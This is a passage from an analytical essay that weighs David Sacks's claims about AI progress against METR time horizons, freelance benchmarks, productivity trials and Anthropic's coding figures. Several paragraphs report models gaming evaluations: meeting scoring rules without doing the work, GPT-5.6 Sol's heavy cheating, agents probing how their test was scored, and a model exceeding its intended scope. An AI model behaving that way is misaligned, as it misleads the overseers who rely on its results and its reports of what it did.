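| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

On the original figures, progress from o3 to GPT-5 almost exactly matched the seven-month trend. Doubling o3's 94 minutes every 212 days gives 136 minutes by 7 August. Since o3 was above the long-run trend, GPT-5 was too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said that AI's ability to work alone "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

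Comparing GPT-5 with o3 could not have revealed a slowdown, though. GPT-5's horizon would have been about 113 minutes if the pace had halved after April, and 94 minutes if there had been no progress. Both figures are well inside the range of 68 to 281 minutes. The errors for different models tend to go in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, but four months is still too short to measure a change of pace.

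The evidence is much stronger over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon was about 25 times GPT-4's. If the horizon had doubled only every 14 months since GPT-4, it would have reached about 23 minutes, far below METR's range for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that took about 33 months. Both gains work out to one doubling about every six months.

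METR's revised estimates raise the gain since GPT-4 to about 60-fold, because the new tasks lowered the estimate for GPT-4 and raised it for the newer model. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake in how it had fitted the curves, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Estimates that can change this much are a poor basis for ranking models released a few months apart, but neither revision comes close to showing a slowdown since 2023.

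### What a time horizon leaves out

METR measured GPT-5's two-hour horizon on tasks with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, so it does not mean that GPT-5 could do half of the two-hour jobs in an office. The researchers rated most of the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as vague goals or the need to coordinate with others. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point reduced models' success by roughly 8 per cent. But success rose about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth.

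Passing automated tests is also easier than producing work that someone would accept. When METR ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

The length of a task depends on who is doing it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take an expert 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore compares its tasks to the work of a new employee or a freelancer.

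A model with a 50 per cent success rate can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A person who knew which tasks were in the first group could give them to GPT-5 with some confidence.

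The number of tasks was small as well. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell, and warns against drawing large conclusions about AGI from them. The small sample is a good reason to distrust the exact figure for GPT-5, but it matters less for the long-run rate, which is based on tasks lasting from one second to many hours. One of the original study's main authors makes much the same distinction in a list of the study's limits for METR (2026). He still stands by the long-run rate, but thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the last. He also notes that horizons differ between fields, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

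### Why the step looked small

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributed the disappointment to more frequent releases "rather than a slowdown in capabilities". People who had followed every release saw the horizon rise from 56 minutes in February to 94 in April and 138 in August, less than doubling each time. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, everyone would have seen a 25-fold jump at once.

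GPT-5 was a much bigger change for ChatGPT's free users than for the reviewers, at least once the router worked, because hardly any free users had been choosing reasoning models before August.

Small gains between models could reflect either frequent releases or a real slowdown, and telling these apart requires dividing each gain by the time it took. Epoch AI found that the best score on its overall index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. GPT-5 scored about 3 points above o3, a rate of 9.5 points a year. That rate could be taken as a sign of a slowdown, but Epoch's uncertainty about GPT-5's score alone was larger than the gap between the two models.

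### The leap from scale that did not come

The computing power used to make GPT-5 gave the sceptics a stronger argument than its scores did. OpenAI had made each numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much computing power as the one before, and many people expected GPT-5 to continue the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that this would have taken 10^27 operations, as many as an ordinary laptop could do in 30 million years. But GPT-5 was probably made with less computing power than GPT-4.5, a large model OpenAI had released in February 2025.

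Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how companies train models. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *post-training*, developers improve its behaviour and reasoning, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Until 2024, most companies used about 100 times as much computing power on pre-training as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's rough example, a company could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, or use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost.

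Epoch thinks OpenAI did not yet know how to apply these post-training methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, and that competition, especially from Anthropic in coding, left it no time to find out. So it applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model. This explanation covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 did once experiments are included.

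GPT-5 was therefore not a test of what another hundredfold increase would do. GPT-4.5 was closer to such a test, and it went badly. Epoch thinks it was probably an attempt at a model OpenAI would have called GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". By August 2025, anyone who had argued in 2023 that bigger pre-training runs would be enough to reach AGI had good reason to be less sure.

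### Marcus and the replies

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had attacked Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI, made this argument in a New York Times essay in September 2025. He accepted that GPT-5 was a step forward but thought it fell far short of the revolution that OpenAI had led people to expect. He argued that so-called scaling laws are generalisations from past results and could stop holding at any time. He wanted researchers to put more effort into other ideas, such as giving AI explicit models of the world and combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods.

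OpenAI had invited this judgement by announcing GPT-5 as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". It was not a significant leap over o3. Marcus was also right that although models have improved with scale, nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Someone who had forecast AGI by extrapolating the growth of pre-training runs should have revised the forecast when the biggest run produced disappointing results.

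Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a reply to the many articles that presented GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled, argues that people misjudged the model because of their expectations. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was obvious to everyone because GPT-3.5 had been of little use except as a proof of concept. By 2025, people were comparing each new model with one that was already useful.

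The evidence from METR and Epoch is a more direct answer to Marcus. Pre-training was producing smaller gains, but companies had found another way to improve their models, and measured progress had sped up. Epoch AI later calculated that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the previous two, with the change around April 2024. Further evidence came in July, a few weeks before GPT-5, when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. OpenAI described it as "a general-purpose reasoning LLM" in an announcement listed among the references of *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), so the result did not come from a program built only for mathematics.

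A sceptic could still answer that post-training had given the field a one-off boost. If a company starts with post-training compute at 1 per cent of pre-training compute and multiplies it by ten every four months, the two are equal after eight months. Each further increase then takes as much compute as scaling up the whole model. Epoch AI itself expected the rapid growth to last little more than another year. In August 2025 this was a sound reason to think that progress might slow later, but not evidence that it had already slowed.

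### What "incremental" supported

GPT-5 made AGI within a few months look less likely, because it still failed about half of METR's two-hour tasks. METR concluded that models similar to GPT-5, even with some further improvement, were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. This conclusion supports Sacks's claim that no takeoff was under way more directly than the closeness of the race does.

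GPT-5 had much less bearing on the years after that. METR's study used a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone, which is about 6.2 doublings from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, a model would reach it around March 2029, and at one every four months, around September 2027. That model would still succeed only half the time, on tidy tasks, so neither date is a forecast for AGI. GPT-5 did little to settle the dispute, because a person who expected the milestone in 2027 and one who expected it in 2029 would both have predicted a model about as good as GPT-5 in August 2025. Sacks's word "evolutionary" describes GPT-5 well, but it would also describe almost every step of a steady exponential rise.

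## What later models could do, and how much direction they needed

After GPT-5's release, it was still unclear whether fast progress would last. The models of the next 16 months did much to settle that question. They also provided evidence on two more of Sacks's claims: that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed heavy prompting and checking, and that forecasts of mass job losses were overhyped.

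### The releases that bear on the dispute

For about three months after GPT-5, "evolutionary" was still a fair description. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming. METR estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes (range 75 to 350) and called this an "on-trend improvement" on GPT-5.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later that month, was a bigger step. Using its original tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 1 hour 54 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. Early in 2026, a METR researcher calculated that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the same researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those software forecasts were much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

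Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it. In June it released two versions of a successor. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that they are the same model, except that the public version, Fable 5, has safeguards that limit what people can do with it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* quotes the company as saying that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

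OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was on sale by October 2026. On the launch page, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, calling Astra a "meaningful step change" both in handling unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learned to do so. A year earlier, Goertzel had said GPT-5 was nowhere near AGI partly because it couldn't keep learning. Astra partly meets that objection, although working out the rules of a new game is much easier than learning a trade over several months.

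On 9 November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 as a model for "the hardest knowledge work and coding problems". The model roughly doubled the best earlier score on a test of paid freelance work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model closest to it on Epoch's index, was available by the middle of the month.

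### Longer tasks than METR could measure

The table gives METR's estimates for leading models from GPT-5 onwards, with 95 per cent ranges. GPT-5's main figure comes from METR's January 2026 list, and GPT-5.6 Sol's comes from a separate report. The others come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced it in October 2026.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
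|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | 26 minutes, on the original tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
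| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5–40), which METR does not consider robust | No estimate |

The doubling time is the number of days between two models divided by the number of doublings between their horizons. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings in 877 days, or one every 148 days. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, it grew from 214 minutes to 1,044 minutes, which is 2.3 doublings in eight months, or one about every 106 days.

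The apparent acceleration is uncertain. Mythos Preview's error range alone allows a doubling time of 62 to 194 days. GPT-5's estimate also predates METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by about 8 per cent. A similar cut for GPT-5 would shorten the later doubling time to about 101 days.

The choice of models affects the doubling time even more. Among OpenAI's models alone, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the horizon doubled about every ten months. METR's fit to the models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158.

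These numbers are harder to reconcile with an industry-wide slowdown. If the old trend of doubling every seven months had continued after GPT-5, the best horizon would have been about 7.9 hours by April 2026, just below the bottom of Mythos Preview's range. Mythos Preview also came close to 20 hours about eight months before the trend would have reached that length.

This brings forward the projected date for reaching one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from Mythos Preview, a doubling every 129 days would reach it around June 2027, and a doubling every seven months would reach it in early 2028. The same calculation from GPT-5's original figure gave dates between September 2027 and March 2029. Part of the change comes from METR's newer tasks, which had already raised GPT-5's estimate.

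By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and on 8 May 2026 it added a notice to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks of eight hours or more were also less reliable than the shorter ones. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and had estimated the rest. Metavert also cites METR's finding that at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, because the model had met the scoring rule without properly doing the work.

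Cheating made the result for GPT-5.6 Sol nearly meaningless. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

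In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. METR therefore built longer tasks, which led to a 20 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

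Ramez Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements have little to do with real work. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The charts he criticises include estimates that other people extrapolated from METR's horizons using Epoch's index. At an 80 per cent success rate, those estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The figures implied by the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either.

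METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than real work, so some gap is expected. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 129 days, real research would reach the forecast horizons about 21 months late. Naam's better argument is about growth rates. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period, but if that difference lasted for years, METR's trend would be a poor guide to when AI could do long research projects.

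### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is closer than METR's tasks to the work Sacks had in mind when he wrote about value to a business. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real commissions. Epoch AI says it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

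For each project, the agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good. A floor plan that is nearly right therefore counts as a failure, as it might for a client.

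*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and 46 colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and found agents performing "near the floor". The table shows how the best score rose. The later figures come from the Center for AI Safety and, for the last two rows, from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Best agent tested | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
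|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | about 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, chance alone could move the last score by about six points either way, far too little to explain the rise. Better equipment may explain some of it. By mid-2026 the testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts until the first had improved them. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, three times the usual limit, because it cost more to run. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same kind of set-up and scored only 8.3 and 6.3 per cent, so the choice of model made a large difference.

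Specialists could often see the failures easily. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no textures.

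The Center for AI Safety also tried to automate the judging by tuning an AI judge to agree, on average, with people's verdicts on older models. This judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. The AI judge ranked models in nearly the right order but accepted far too many projects from the newer ones, partly because checking a project well requires opening its files in professional software and inspecting them, which agents still did poorly.

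Whether trying an AI first saves money depends on its success rate and the cost of checking its work. Suppose an AI attempt costs $50 and a freelancer would charge $200. The client saves the $200 only when the AI succeeds, so it has to succeed more than a quarter of the time to be worth the $50, even if checking is free. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the client saves an average of $5 in freelancer fees per attempt, a tenth of what the attempt costs. At 41.3 per cent, the average is about $83, which leaves up to $33 for checking. Agents like those of October 2025 would have been a waste of money on such projects, while Fable 5.2 could be worth trying if checking is quick.

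The index cannot be converted into a time horizon. METR's method relies on models failing more often on tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern among these projects. The models it tested in mid-2026 still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, yet they took only minutes to finish some jobs that take a person hours. These results fit well with Sacks's remark that AI was advancing along only some dimensions of intelligence.

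Even a score of 100 per cent would not mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review of three such tests, that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with them when they change their minds.

### A famous proof and fifty calculations

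The change since GPT-5 was even greater in mathematics. In August 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt did not find GPT-5 noticeably better than earlier models for his work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it under the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the important zeros of a particular function all lie on a single line, which puts a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed.

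Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed with his own computer checks that it also proves the generalised hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

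The computer check matters for Sacks's argument because it removes most of the work of verifying the proof. Reading the 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take a person about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 working years. With Lean, people only have to make sure that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program is sound.

In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." It is hard to say how much of the achievement came from that guidance. Choosing a good approach may be most of the work in solving a hard problem, and Alpöge could recognise a promising one. But mathematicians with similar judgement had worked on this problem for more than 160 years without solving it, so Claude's contribution must have been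 very large.

Physicists tested a more ordinary kind of research in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026). They collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, so that a model could not have seen the answers. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in their own solutions.

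A model with a true success rate of about 90 per cent could occasionally do this well on a set of just 50 problems, though even that rate would be remarkable for work at this level. The model's work also exposed errors in the people's work, the reverse of the roles Sacks described. But people had picked the problems and defined each one precisely enough to have a single right answer. Researchers can spend longer working out which calculation is worth doing than they spend doing it.

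### Objectives, prompting and checking

Sacks's "objective function" could mean the overall aim of a project or the smaller aims within it. Someone animating an advertisement has to decide what each scene should achieve, and a mathematician has to decide which intermediate results to prove first. By late 2026, models were making such decisions throughout long projects, so "zero" is wrong for those models if Sacks meant the smaller aims.

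His claim holds up much better for the overall aim, which a person chose in each of the successful cases. A client wrote the brief, the physicists wrote the questions, and Alpöge directed the early work on the proof. When METR asked models to supply more of the direction themselves, the results were poor. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests in METR's November update. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

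METR had noticed the same weakness in Mythos 5, which sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to put first. Epoch found similar evidence in its study of real office work, where no model met its standard for employees.

The likely cause is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score the result immediately, as with a program or a proof, and less well when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. People disagree about how much skill carries over from easily scored tasks to the others. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and saw a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

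METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents involved in a hacking incident had apparently acted mainly to find out how their test was scored, an aim nobody had given them. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on one test, but it cannot show that Astra would behave as well in situations the test does not cover. This evidence contradicts what Sacks said about objectives but supports his view that people have to watch what the models do.

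His claim about prompting has held up least well. For 99 of the 240 freelance projects, Fable 5.2 needed no more from the client than a professional had needed. In the mid-2026 set-up, a second AI gave criticism between drafts, a job Sacks had assigned to a person. He had acknowledged in November 2025 that agents might change this, but expected them to do best with narrow jobs. An 11-hour commission is broader than the tasks he described, though much narrower than selling a company's product unaided.

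People no longer needed to check the work in some fields, but their checking remained essential in others. In the earlier example of Srinivasan's "middle-to-middle" limit, a person still spent two hours explaining a ten-hour job and two hours checking the result. If a computer does the checking, the person spends only the two hours explaining, and so works five times as fast instead of two and a half times. Formal mathematics is now close to this. The ring, the floor plan and the research report still need human checking, because only a person who knows the field can reliably tell good work from work that merely looks good.

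### Jobs

In August 2025, Sacks called "apocalyptic predictions of job loss" overhyped, and no job losses on that scale had occurred by late 2026. Companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is about one job for every 1,600 people employed in the United States. The count could be too low, since it leaves out companies that did not mention AI in their filings, or too high, since companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

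Call centres show a clearer effect. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment in the industry was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The fall in employment over nearly three years was far smaller than in the forecasts Sacks was attacking, in which half of all knowledge workers would soon lose their jobs.

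Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that nearly 53 per cent of people had taken up generative AI within three years of its reaching the mass market. Neither personal computers nor the internet had spread as quickly. Widespread use with few job losses fits Sacks's expectation that AI would mostly complement workers. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new technology, in which case larger losses could still come later.

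The timing of the data limits what they can show about the newest models. Companies made those 100,000 cuts while the share of the freelance projects that the best agents did acceptably rose from about 3 per cent to about 16 per cent. Fable 5.2 reached 41 per cent only in November, too late to have affected any of these figures.

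## Whether AI had begun to speed up its own development

In August 2025 Sacks said that AI was not in a loop of recursive self-improvement. This claim bears more directly on takeoff than anything he said about benchmark scores, but it is harder to check because the work happens inside AI companies. The best experiment of 2025 supported him. The evidence from 2026 is less favorable to him, though most of it comes from one company, Anthropic, and much of it measures code rather than progress in AI.

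### How the loop would work

To improve a company's AI models, researchers repeatedly choose an idea, write the code to try it, run an experiment on a small model and study the result. They put the ideas that work into the next large model. If AI does some of this work, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more of it.

A shortage of computing power can limit how much AI speeds up its own development. An AI that proposes ten times as many experiments is of limited use to a company with enough chips for only twice as many. Some experiments are also slow, since training a large model takes weeks or months. Someone has to judge which experiments are worth the chips and the time. The easy improvements also tend to come first, so later ones take more work to find.

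A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow parts matter. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 80 per cent of it ten times as fast, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 hours, so the project could never go more than five times as fast.

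A company that kept up a 3.6-fold speed-up would make as much progress each year as it used to make in 3.6 years. That would be a huge change but not a runaway loop, because the pace would rise once and then level off. A runaway loop requires the speed-up to keep growing, and to do so faster than the problems get harder.

Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop. Each generation doubles the speed of research, but the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work. The generations then take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and all of them together take no more than four years. If research instead gets 1.5 times as fast and the work doubles, the generations take 12, 16 and about 21 months, so progress slows even though each generation speeds up research.

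If people still do a fifth of the work, AI can speed up development at most fivefold, and the rising difficulty of further progress eventually outweighs that gain. A runaway loop therefore requires AI to take over all or most of the work that people still do.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

Programming was the part of AI research that models did best in 2025, so it was the natural place to look for a speed-up. In July, a month before Sacks's post, METR published a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, such as bugs to fix and features to add. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

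The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and those in machine learning 38 per cent.

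If coding is half of a researcher's job, a slowdown of that size makes the whole job take almost 10 per cent longer, whereas AI would have to make researchers faster to speed up its own development. But the study tested AI under difficult conditions. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the standards for accepting changes were very high. Fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. A researcher who writes a rough program to test an idea and throws it away the next day is much better placed to benefit. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

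METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took those ten an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 newcomers the estimate was 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

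By then the experiment was becoming less reliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. AI speeds up such tasks the most, so the true effect was probably larger than the estimate. METR called its data very weak evidence of how much larger, but thought AI was likely helping more than it had a year before.

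In August 2025, the direct evidence supported Sacks. The trial is also a reason to distrust much of the later evidence, because people who were slower with AI believed they were faster.

### Anthropic's figures

The fullest account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

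Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures lines of code rather than their value. In March it also polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's work on how people overestimate such gains.

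In one test that does not depend on people's impressions, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast. The comparison between models still shows them improving very quickly at a task that is part of building AI.

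Fortune (2026) noted that the company published all this while preparing to go public, and impressive figures for Claude are good advertising. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports that Sacks has accused Anthropic's leaders of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that they want rules that would burden their competitors. The news site *What's Happening Now* quotes him mocking a company that warns of self-improvement ending humanity and then races "ahead anyway". His complaint about Anthropic's conduct is fair, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

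Anthropic's system cards, which report a new model's test results, were more restrained. The April card for Mythos Preview put the effect of AI "well short of" a lasting doubling in the pace of the company's progress and described the gains as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The tone had changed a little by June, when the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as the reason for new measures (excerpted in Willison, 2026).

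### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out how the amount of code could increase eightfold while progress less than doubled.

If coding was half of a researcher's job before AI, and the other half (thinking, planning, reading results) goes no faster, then by Amdahl's law the job can at most double in speed. The researcher could then use at most twice as much code, but Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much. So the strict version of the bottleneck can't be right here, unless much of the extra code is nearly worthless. People seem able to substitute some code for other work, perhaps by running five quick tests of a question they would once have thought through.

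Kwa therefore used a looser formula common in economics, in which output equals code^β × other work^(1−β) and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With β at one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. The answer stayed between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code replaces other work.

Counting lines of code may overstate the gain. In METR's trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same sort of task when they had AI. If Anthropic's code has grown in the same way by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, the gain per researcher falls to a factor of about two. Staff may also be writing programs that nobody needed. Kwa settled on a factor of roughly 2.5, and said that others at METR disagreed with him.

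Research needs chips as well as labour, so making researchers more productive speeds up a company's research by a smaller factor. Kwa used a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research grows as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. On that estimate, researchers who get 2.5 times as much done speed up research by a factor of about 1.7. To double the pace, they would have to get 3.5 times as much done, which Kwa thought could happen within a year or so.

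These exponents are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. But they can explain Anthropic's figures, in which an engineer adds eight times as much code and gets two or three times as much done, while the company's research goes less than twice as fast. Kwa did not find this reassuring, because the companies' computing power was tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies the speed of research by about 1.6 each year without help from AI.

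### From more code to finished work

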